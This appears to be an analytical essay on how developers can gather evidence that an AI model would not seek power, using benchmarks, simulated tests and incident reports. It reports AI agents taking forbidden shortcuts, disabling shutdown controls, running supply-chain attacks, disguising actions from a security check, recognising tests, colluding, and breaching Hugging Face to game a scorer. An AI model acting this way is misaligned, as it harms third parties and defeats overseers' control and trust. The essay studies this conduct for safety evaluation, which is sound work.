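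Carlsmith gives an example where a similar inference seems safe. Developers train an AI not to press a button that would give it more computing power and help it with almost any task. They have never been able to test the AI with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, but they can leave fans of several other teams out of the training and check that the AI still doesn't press the button when it meets them. If it passes, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans, provided that the AI is not trying to mislead the developers.

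The inference works because meeting Dolphins fans is much like meeting the other fans. The change from safe to dangerous inputs may not closely resemble any change that developers can test beforehand, because it changes how much power the AI could gain. In the two-room world, we could repaint the front room many times and confirm that the agent stays at its desk, but we would learn very little about what it would do with the door open.

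If an AI wants to reach the dangerous inputs and knows which situations developers can test, it has a reason to behave well in those situations. Its good behaviour there is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave in others. Even an AI that turns down a real opportunity to seek power may be waiting for a better one.

Carlsmith also expects fewer tests to be safe as AI systems improve. An ordinary conversation is a safe test for a weak system but might not be for one that is extremely good at manipulating people. Other situations would be safe to test, but testers cannot create them, such as one in which somebody really has cured cancer.

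### Trusting a friend

These arguments may seem to count against every generalisation, since every generalisation goes beyond its data. Everything we have observed about bread is compatible with its becoming poisonous tomorrow, but people still eat it. Carlsmith grants that generalising without room for mistakes might not be so hard in itself. Engineers, for example, landed people on the moon without practising there first. He is also confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, even if the friend has never had one.

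This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that failing to identify a disposition leaves us knowing nothing about it. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and they may already have been very good. If Carlsmith has excellent reasons to put the chance that his friend would kill him at one in a million, a year in which the friend has no opportunity to do so leaves it at one in a million. A year without opportunities also left the chance that the agent at the desk was acquisitive at 10%. We can trust the friend more than the agent because of what we knew before the year began.

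The bread example is less helpful because its rival hypothesis requires bread to change next Tuesday for no reason. Training might similarly favour simple policies and so rule out policies that behave well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro answers that his conditional policy was easy to train, but he trained it on examples that called for exactly that policy. A stronger answer is that the acquisitive agent does not need a special rule for open doors. It has the same aims before and after someone unlocks the door, and only its options change. Carlsmith similarly argues that seeking power when it becomes available would not be bizarre in the way that starting to worship the spaghetti monster on first meeting a Dolphins fan would be, because power is useful for so many aims.

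Trust in a friend rests partly on what other people have done. Carlsmith's friend may never have had the chance to kill a friend, but many other people have, and very few have taken it. He has probably also had smaller opportunities to do harm, such as a secret he could have told or money he could have kept. Carlsmith can also judge from his own mind, which probably resembles his friend's in many ways.

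Armstrong and Mindermann add a less obvious item to this list, the *normative assumptions* people share about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These assumptions let Carlsmith dismiss the idea that his friend has always wanted to kill him but has been too incompetent to succeed.

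Much of this does not carry over to a trained model. We cannot learn what a model is like by introspection, as Carlsmith notes, and we have no long history of models with power. We can look at earlier models, but a new model may differ from them in its training and abilities, and if they were restricted too, their records also do not show how they would act given the opportunity to seek power. We may also apply our normative assumptions to a model because it writes like a person, although we have little evidence that they are reliable for something so different from us. Probably unlike the friend's kindness, a model's good behaviour may come from a process that rewarded it whenever an examiner found it harmless, which makes it harder to tell whether the model is harmless or has only learned to appear so.

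Evidence from smaller opportunities carries over best, and developers can collect far more of it from a model than anyone could from a person. They can test the model in many more situations, change one detail at a time and repeat the tests after each round of training. Carlsmith thinks this could eventually give people more reason to trust an AI of roughly human ability with an option to take over the world than to trust a human with the same option. That may be right, but it is a low standard. You can be sure that a friend would not commit murder and still have no reason to offer him absolute power. Carlsmith agrees that the AI ultimately has to be safe, not just safer than a person. Developers may also be able to replace some of the missing background knowledge with evidence about how they trained the model or what happens inside it.

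Trust in a person, like the disposition claim, covers only the person as he is now. Carlsmith contrasts giving a kind, honest person the chance to kill you and take your money with giving him the same chance after he takes a drug that makes him much more intelligent. The drug might change him in ways that nothing in his past would have revealed. Carlsmith therefore advises developers to make an AI more capable while its options are still safe, and to test the more capable version thoroughly before giving it dangerous options.

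## Evidence from tests that offer a simulated opportunity

A company that wonders whether its sealed assistant would rent a server without permission does not have to connect it to the internet to find out. It can build an imitation of the internet, with a rental site that accepts orders and sends back invented confirmations, and set a task that an extra server would make easier. An assistant that places an order has tried to gain resources, although it gains none. If the assistant never places one, the company may argue like this:

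1. The test contained an apparent way to gain something unauthorised, and gaining it would have helped with the task.
2. The assistant noticed this and understood both its use and the rule against it.
3. The assistant took it for real.
4. The assistant chose to leave it alone.
5. What the assistant does when it takes an opportunity for real is what it would do with a real one.

If the premises are all true, the assistant would leave a real opportunity alone. The log shows only that the assistant placed no order, and any of the premises could still be false. If the assistant never found the rental site, for instance, the company learns no more from the clean log than from the sealed machine's log.

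### Seven office tasks with shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on tasks that an agent might face as a remote office worker. The agent types commands on an isolated computer containing policy documents, logs and tools. Each task has an official route and a shortcut that usually breaks a rule.

| Task | Official route | Shortcut |
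|---|---|---|
| Validate a ledger audit | Reconcile the accounts and run the official check | Transfer funds into a restricted reserve so that the audit passes |
| Deal with a cloud budget shortfall | Scale services and request an extension | Take another team's credits without finance approval |
| Submit a training job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Use a more privileged account |
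| Continue a software release during maintenance | Pause if maintenance blocks the release | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before a cost-control shutdown | Save a copy and request an extension | Disable the shutdown controls |
| Finish an analysis before a machine's retirement | Submit it with the official tool | Interfere with the machine's retirement |
| Answer support tickets | Use the official queue to hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

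Several of these shortcuts serve classic instrumental goals by letting the agent gain resources, avoid a shutdown or keep a memory. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to come across it while reading files and trying tools.

The researchers ran each task in eight variants, and each model attempted every variant three times, for 168 runs per model and 1,680 in all. A program checked the state of the computer to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so its count did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the model's reasoning. The program found 84 cases, and the researchers added two after reading the records, for a total of 86, or 5.1% of the runs.

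| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with the agent under observation | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Success critical, with the stakes framed as existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

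Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts can be calculated from the total and the differences they report. Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, a rise of 15.7 percentage points, while raising the stakes had almost no effect.

In one blocked run, GLM-5.1 had done what the rules allowed and was still 500 credits short. It took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

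Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86 cases (66.3%). Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Of the 86 cases, 73 occurred in the budget, release and retirement tasks.

The 5.1% is an average over very different conditions. Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%, when the rules clearly forbade it and the official route was open. When the official route was blocked, the rate was 17.6%. A benchmark with more blocked variants would have given a higher overall figure for the same models.

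For the two models with clean records, the blocked runs are the most informative, because a model that can finish its task by the official route gives up little by obeying the rules. Each model had only 21 such runs. A model that takes the shortcut in 13% of blocked runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of never taking it in 21. Even this calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which three repetitions of the same task may not be.

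The researchers also had other language models review the records of all 86 cases, and this review supported the program's verdict in 83. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69, before acting, it had opened a document that set out the rules. Two of the other three cases look like false alarms, in which the program counted reading a file as changing it.

Most agents that took the shortcut had therefore at least seen the rule. The systematic audit did not cover runs in which the agent did not take the shortcut. In those runs, the agent may have considered the shortcut and rejected it, or never thought of it. GPT-5.5 mentioned in its budget report that a transfer would need finance approval, so it had noticed the option in that run.

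### When the shortcut is useless

The two variants that permit a shortcut test whether agents respond to an incentive, because the shortcut helps with the task in only one of them. An agent that used the shortcut out of habit or because it was available should have used it about as often in both. The agents used it 17 times when it helped and once when it did not, a difference of 7.6 percentage points in the rate of use.

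This is good evidence that the test offered something the models would use, and that they used it partly because it was useful. It is not evidence of power-seeking, because an agent that uses a permitted shortcut stays within its authority. The forbidden shortcut was just as useful in the baseline, but the agents took it only 4 times. The prohibition seems to have deterred most of them until obeying it meant failing the task.

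That pattern fits Carlsmith's account of competing motives, because blocking the official route makes the alternative to the shortcut worse without changing the shortcut itself. The result may also explain why calling the task critical made no difference, since an agent that can succeed honestly doesn't need the shortcut, however much it wants to succeed.

In a smaller follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most cases, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The researchers then tried three changes separately: a reminder to report obstacles, a clear statement of the rule in the prompt, and an approved way to record that the official route was blocked. Each change reduced the count to 4 of 18. When the models had the approved way to report, 14 of the 18 runs ended in an accepted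 report. These samples are small, but they suggest that some of the rule-breaking happened because the models had no acceptable way to stop.

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is uninformative about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, because neither model took the shortcut in either condition. They might have avoided it whatever the alternative, or only because the official route was good enough. A variant that permits the shortcut and blocks the official route would help distinguish these explanations. If a model took the shortcut in that variant, but not when a rule against it was the only change, this would show that the model could find the shortcut, had a use for it, and left it alone because of the rule.

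### Higher rates from harsher tests

Other tests have produced much higher rates. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation (an AI copying or deploying itself without human oversight). It pairs each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or the prospect of more autonomy, to make 5,874 tasks.

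In each scenario, the researchers give the agent a safe tool and a harmful one and tell it that both achieve the same result. The safe tool always returns an error. The researchers warn the agent not to use the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The harmful tool is only a stand-in, so using it does nothing dangerous. This lets the researchers test what a model would do with an ability it does not yet have.

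Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for choosing harmful tools under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but left the tools' functions and the warnings unchanged. If o4-mini had been avoiding the tools because of their consequences, the new names should have made little difference. So when a model turns down tools with alarming names, this may show only that it avoids such names, not that it understood what it was turning down.

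Hopman and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of an AI's developers or users. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the study used realistic scenarios about self-preservation, acquiring resources and protecting a goal from change. The models rarely schemed, but short prompt passages encouraging them to act independently could greatly change how often they did.

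The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested something closer to the behaviour that has caused recent incidents. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave OpenAI's models simulated hacking challenges with a list of permitted targets. The models began with a summary of many failed attempts, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. They tested whether a model would try to reach its target through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people maintain and use. Such an attack would give the model unauthorised access and harm people who had nothing to do with the challenge.

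The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Other language models simulated the internet, so no attack could reach anyone. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, did so in none of its runs. Some runs ended while a model was still working on an earlier stage of the attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

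The studies counted different acts under different conditions, so these figures do not show that GPT-6 Astra is about six times as inclined to seek power as the average model in *Instrumental Choices*, or that Gemini 2.5 Pro is worse than either. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted unapproved transfers, overridden controls and similar acts, and their average includes runs in which the shortcut was permitted or the official route worked. Sehwag and colleagues counted choices of a harmful tool in scenarios where the safe one never worked. Souly and colleagues counted attempts to deliver malicious code in scenarios they designed to elicit such behaviour, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. Hopman and colleagues counted only cases that involved covert pursuit of a misaligned goal.

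The choice of cases can greatly change the rate, even within one benchmark. The follow-up with the Gemini models had a rate of 72% because it used only the two models, the three tasks and the one condition with the most shortcuts. The 72% and the 5.1% are both correct, but neither estimates how often these models would misbehave in an ordinary office.

Comparisons within one test are more useful. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same scenarios, and the gap between their results is too large to be sampling error. The gap could still reflect differences in how the models reacted to the simulation.

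### Models that stop for practical reasons

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI report, extends the hacking test to eight models, including several from Anthropic. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% (slightly more than in the first report), Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

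The two models with a rate of zero provide different evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, to find out why they stopped. When Opus 5.5 did not go through with an attack, it mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 also sometimes developed and tested an attack without delivering it.

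On this evidence, GPT-5.5 may have given up on attacking because it did not expect to succeed, so the absence of attacks does not show that it chose to leave the opportunity alone. If it did give up for that reason, an easier opportunity or a more capable version of the same model could lead to attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its two successors.

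One weakness of the analysis is that a model's chain of thought may not give its real reasons. Many runs also contained mixed reasons that were hard to classify. Still, a model that cites obstacles is less reassuring than one that rejects the plan, even if neither account is fully reliable. Experimenters can check the explanation by removing the obstacles and rerunning the test.

### Conflicting and ambiguous instructions

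A model can appear to seek power because it has misunderstood what the researchers wanted. The clearest dispute of this kind is over shutdown experiments. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), among others, reported that models solving simple maths problems often sabotaged a shutdown before they had finished. A reanalysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), cited by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, indicates that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to prompt wording can explain much of this behaviour.

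Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a model told to answer as many questions as possible and also to let itself be shut down has conflicting instructions. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better. That wavering would not be considered a threat to humanity, so experimenters should test whether the shutdown makes any difference to the model's behavior.

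The title refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers reported remarkable exchanges with their animals until Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI scheming risks repeating this history. They object that researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often work without hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in exaggerated terms.

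One of Summerfield and colleagues' examples is a study of models that cheated at chess against a strong program. The researchers counted some unexpected moves as hacks because a model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might simply have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated more plainly, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They also doubt that elaborate fictional scenarios reveal much about a model's tendencies, because an actor can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

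Many of these criticisms apply equally to reassuring results. If role-play makes misbehaviour hard to interpret, it also makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because the model may be playing a conscientious employee. A study without a control condition cannot show why a model did not take an opportunity.

*Instrumental Choices* avoids several of the problems. It counts every run, uses ordinary office work instead of dramatic fiction, and changes one feature of the task at a time. In one variant, vague rules raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 14, so ambiguity matters, but agents also broke clear rules.

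AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra leads to a similar conclusion. The standard instructions listed the permitted networks and did not include the public internet, but a model might have read the list as incomplete. Souly and colleagues therefore took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and added a sentence saying that anything not on the list was out of scope. The most serious behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour in those scenarios depended on the missing statement, but some persisted after the added sentence left little room for misunderstanding.

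In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It received an automatic reply to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting in its chain of thought that nobody had written it. Such a reply might understandably mislead a model that thought it came from a person, but treating it as permission is harder to excuse when the model recognised that it was automatic.

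A developer who wants to support the disposition claim needs both kinds of test. Tests with explicit rules show whether a model will break them. But in deployment nobody will have written down every prohibition, so the claim will usually cover some situations where the model has to infer that it lacks permission.

### Whether the model takes the test for real

A model's suspicions about a test can distort the result in either direction. A model with *simulation awareness* has noticed signs that its surroundings are artificial, and may do things it would not do to real people, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. If a model suspects that researchers are testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, it may behave better than usual and so look safer than it is.

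Järviniemi and colleagues made the newest measurements, again from the models' chains of thought in the hacking test. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other six models in fewer than 10%. Most models described the internet services they were using as real more often than as simulated, and many did both in a single run.

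Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. Anthropic's more recent models raised the possibility much more often during runs and attacked much less. They may have attacked less because they have better values or because they are better at recognising the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

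*Instrumental Choices*, by contrast, found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs (0.65%). In ten of those 11, the model took no shortcut. The lower figure may reflect more ordinary tasks and different models, but it also reflects limited access to the models' reasoning. Some providers encrypt that reasoning, and the search did not cover the encrypted parts, whereas AISI had full access to the chain of thought of every model it studied.

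All these figures count what models wrote, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Summerfield and colleagues add that researchers can easily read too much into the phrase "evaluation awareness". A model's ability to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations doesn't show that it knows when it is being tested itself. Questioning Mythos 5 after the test has a similar weakness, because the model may have worked out the test's purpose only when asked.

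A model's remarks about its surroundings can also be wrong, or can serve as an excuse. GPT-6 Astra once concluded that a string was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the string did have 64. Souly and colleagues report that the model sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. They think that simulation awareness may have contributed to its behaviour, but that its remarks about simulation may sometimes have justified an attack without causing it.

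Järviniemi and colleagues examined this possibility in a follow-up to a real incident in which Mythos 5 targeted people outside one of AISI's tests while stating that they were simulated. The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before it acted and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

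After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception, though it also showed more signs of suspecting an alignment test.

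A company therefore cannot establish that a model believed an opportunity was real just by asking it. Mythos 5 could answer correctly about the target and still act as if the answer had no bearing on its task. The company also cannot safely discard every bad run in which a model said its surroundings were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. That advice seems right, although a run in which the model really believed that nobody could be harmed is weaker evidence about what it would do to a real person.

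Test designers try to reduce the problem by making simulations more convincing. *PropensityBench*, AISI's test and *SchemeArena* (2026) all use simulated tools. In *SchemeArena*, a language model invents the results of every tool call. Invented results can contain errors that a capable model will notice. Souly and colleagues gave their simulator extra tools for calculations it tended to get wrong and let it correct earlier mistakes, but GPT-6 Astra still found some errors.

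Realism also limits what a test can offer. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept their stakes low partly so that the tasks would not look like tests. An unguarded route to 500 cloud credits is believable, but a model might reasonably suspect a test if it found one to a bank's payment system. The most convincing simulations will therefore tend to offer small gains, and a model that passes them up may still seek larger ones. OpenAI similarly concedes in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

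### What a hundred clean tests are worth

Suppose the company gives its assistant 100 simulated opportunities to seek power and it behaves well every time. Suppose also that a power-seeking policy would have a 5% chance of acting in each test, independently of the others, and that a mild policy would never act. The power-seeking policy would then have a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of passing all 100 tests, so a clean record is about 169 times as likely under the mild policy. If the company began with a 10% probability that its assistant was power-seeking, that probability falls to about 0.07%.

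Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a power-seeking policy would recognise every test and behave well in all of them. Its chance of a clean record is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.503

The record now favours the mild policy by slightly less than 2 to 1, which lowers the probability that the assistant is power-seeking only from 10% to 5.3%. A longer record would hardly help, as with the patient agents outside the locked room. In general, if a power-seeking policy has probability *q* of recognising every test, no number of clean tests can favour the mild policy by more than 1/*q* to 1. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers the case in which *q* is 1 and the tests cannot distinguish the two policies.

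The company can't take *q* directly from published rates of evaluation awareness. Suppose the policy has a 50% chance of recognising each test, independently of the rest. On average it still recognises half of them, but it now acts in 2.5% of all tests and has only about an 8% chance of getting through 100 tests without acting. A clean record would favour the mild policy by about 12.6 to 1 and reduce the probability that the assistant is power-seeking to 0.9%. The limit on the value of repetition is the chance that the same feature, such as an error the simulator always makes, gives every test away.

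The result also depends on the assumed 5%. If a power-seeking policy acted in only one test in a thousand, it would have about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the company's 10% estimate would fall only to about 9.1%.

Better tests can provide more evidence than additional ones. For a rough illustration, suppose a power-seeking policy took forbidden shortcuts at the average rates in *Instrumental Choices*, which were 2% with the official route open and 17.6% with it blocked. Then 100 clean runs with the route open would favour a mild policy over this one by about 7.5 to 1, while 20 clean runs with the route blocked would favour it by about 48 to 1. These ratios assume that the power-seeking policy recognised none of the tests, since a policy that recognised them all would pass either set.

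The company should therefore use tests in which gaining unauthorised power would make a real difference to the task, and vary them enough that no single clue identifies them all as tests. It could also try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity, or give it a real opportunity to seek power where the possible harm is small enough.

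## Evidence from real opportunities

A company can learn how its assistant responds to a real opportunity to seek power by deliberately widening the assistant's permissions, starting with one that could do little damage. It can also study what the assistant did after a barrier failed by accident. In both cases the servers, accounts and strangers' computers are real, so the company does not have to assume that behaviour in a simulation carries over to the real world.

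It still has to find out what the assistant believed, because a model can also take real surroundings for a simulation or a test.

Collecting evidence from real opportunities is also slow and risky. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that its assistant misuses a permission less than once in 1,000 opportunities. It needs to observe about 3,000 opportunities without any misuse, because an assistant with a misuse rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of getting through that many. A simulation can generate these opportunities with little effort. In real work, the company has to wait for them to arise, nobody holds the other conditions constant, and any of them may end in harm. People also notice misuse more readily than restraint, so a list of incidents usually shows how often a model took an opportunity but not how often it passed one up.

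### Widening permissions in steps

Suppose the company gives its assistant an account for buying computing time, with a balance of $10 and a rule that it must ask before spending. If the assistant always asks, the company raises the balance to $100, then to $1,000, and so on. Each step relies on an argument like this:

1. At the present level, the assistant had chances to spend without asking, noticed them and would have gained by taking them.
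2. The company would have found out if it had taken one.
3. Whatever held the assistant back will still hold it back at the next level.
4. The same policy will be running there.

The company can check most of this. It can make sure that some tasks are hard to finish without extra computing time, compare the account statements with the requests, and avoid retraining the model between steps. The third premise is harder to check because it depends on why the assistant asks. A larger balance doesn't matter if the assistant asks because there is a rule, but it could remove the assistant's reason for restraint if it asks because $100 is not worth the risk of losing its access.

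Good conduct at one level is strong evidence about the next if misconduct would grow gradually. For example, a policy that spends without asking on 1% of tasks at the first level, 2% at the second and 3% at the third has about a 0.2% chance of a clean record over 100 tasks at each level. The company would almost certainly catch it while the sums were small.

A policy whose choice depends on a threshold, like those of the lax and ambitious agents described earlier, gives no such warning. Suppose there are ten levels, and the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant will start spending without asking at one of them, with each level equally likely. The chance that it does so at the first level is 1%. If it passes five levels without doing so, the chance that it is this kind of agent falls to 5.3%, but the chance that it starts at the sixth level is still about 1%. After nine such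 levels, the chance that it starts at the tenth is 1.1%. Good behavior at earlier levels rules out those thresholds but doesn't make the next one less likely. If each level multiplies the balance by ten, the expected loss also grows about tenfold from one level to the next.

Smaller steps limit how much is at stake when the assistant crosses its threshold, but they don't make it less likely to cross. The company can learn more by varying the reasons for restraint while the balance is low. For instance, it could let the assistant see that nobody has reviewed the account for a month. If the assistant then starts spending $10 without asking, it has shown that its earlier restraint depended on the risk of being caught.

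Widening the assistant's permissions in steps also requires a restriction claim at every level, namely that the remaining barriers would keep the loss tolerable and that the company could withdraw the permission. This is feasible for a small account, but not when the next permission would let the assistant do something irreversible. An assistant with a threshold policy may not seek power until it has that permission.

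### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of widening that uncovered problems in time. OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access to a model that could work unaided for very long periods, and the model then did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It had been told to post its results only to an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. The conflicting instructions may explain why it tried to post publicly, but they don't explain why it bypassed the restrictions to do so.

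In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing from the check, and said so in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. This is some evidence that it was not trying to deceive the user, but it deliberately tried to gain access that it knew someone had blocked.

Earlier models had behaved better at similar barriers, where OpenAI says they would stop and return to the user. They may have stopped because they gave up easily, as GPT-5.5 seems to have done in AISI's simulated hacking test, though someone who had watched only those models could have concluded that they respected the limits. If they did give up easily, their clean record was no reason to expect restraint from a more persistent model.

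OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It also trained the model further after finding that its models retained instructions less well over long runs. Some of the misconduct may therefore have come from losing track of a limit, although the model that disguised its actions was clearly still taking the limit into account.

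OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines under its owner's name and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines, for no good reason. This did little harm, but it should still count when assessing the disposition claim, which is about what the model attempts, whether or not it causes damage.

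OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging evidence about the model and safeguards combined, but it cannot show how much the model's disposition had improved, because OpenAI had changed the policy and the architecture at the same time.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that its agents might have been behind a much larger breach. The account described an internal deployment, but this breach had begun in evaluations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a test program through one specified flaw.

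*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. OpenAI states in its own technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

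The incident refuted a restriction claim, and OpenAI had some warning that the claim might be false. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In late June, agents compromised an internal system, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the routes it had found, and on 7 July it resumed its cyber evaluations. By the next day, agents were communicating again through a different route.

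Closing the known routes was a reasonable repair to the architecture. But the June activity also showed what these agents tended to do when a task went badly, and this evidence about their policy still applied after the repair.

### What the agents wanted

Gaining unauthorised access is power-seeking whatever its purpose, so the attack qualifies. The agents' motive is less clear. They may have sought the access for its own sake or for their assigned task, or they may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

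Misunderstandings about permission probably explain little of this behaviour. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended, and that none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

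The agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. They had already worked out how to produce answers that would have passed, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked a company largely because of this belief, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check. An agent acts on the incentives it believes it has, so a developer who knows that an action is pointless can't assume that the agent knows it too.

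Most of the evidence suggests that the benchmark was the motive. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
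| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think learning how to fool the scorer mattered more. In both accounts, access to Hugging Face was an instrumental goal. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

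OpenAI's data on the tasks support this reading. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In *Instrumental Choices*, too, models broke clear rules mostly when the official route was blocked. One leading coordinator also hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the programs it had to attack, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Under Ward and colleagues' test of intention, this suggests that it wanted the access as a means to an end. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead.

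The task was meant to measure skill at exploiting a particular flaw, but the agents pursued a passing score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This is a useful correction, because "pursuit of the task" can make the actions sound more innocent than they were.

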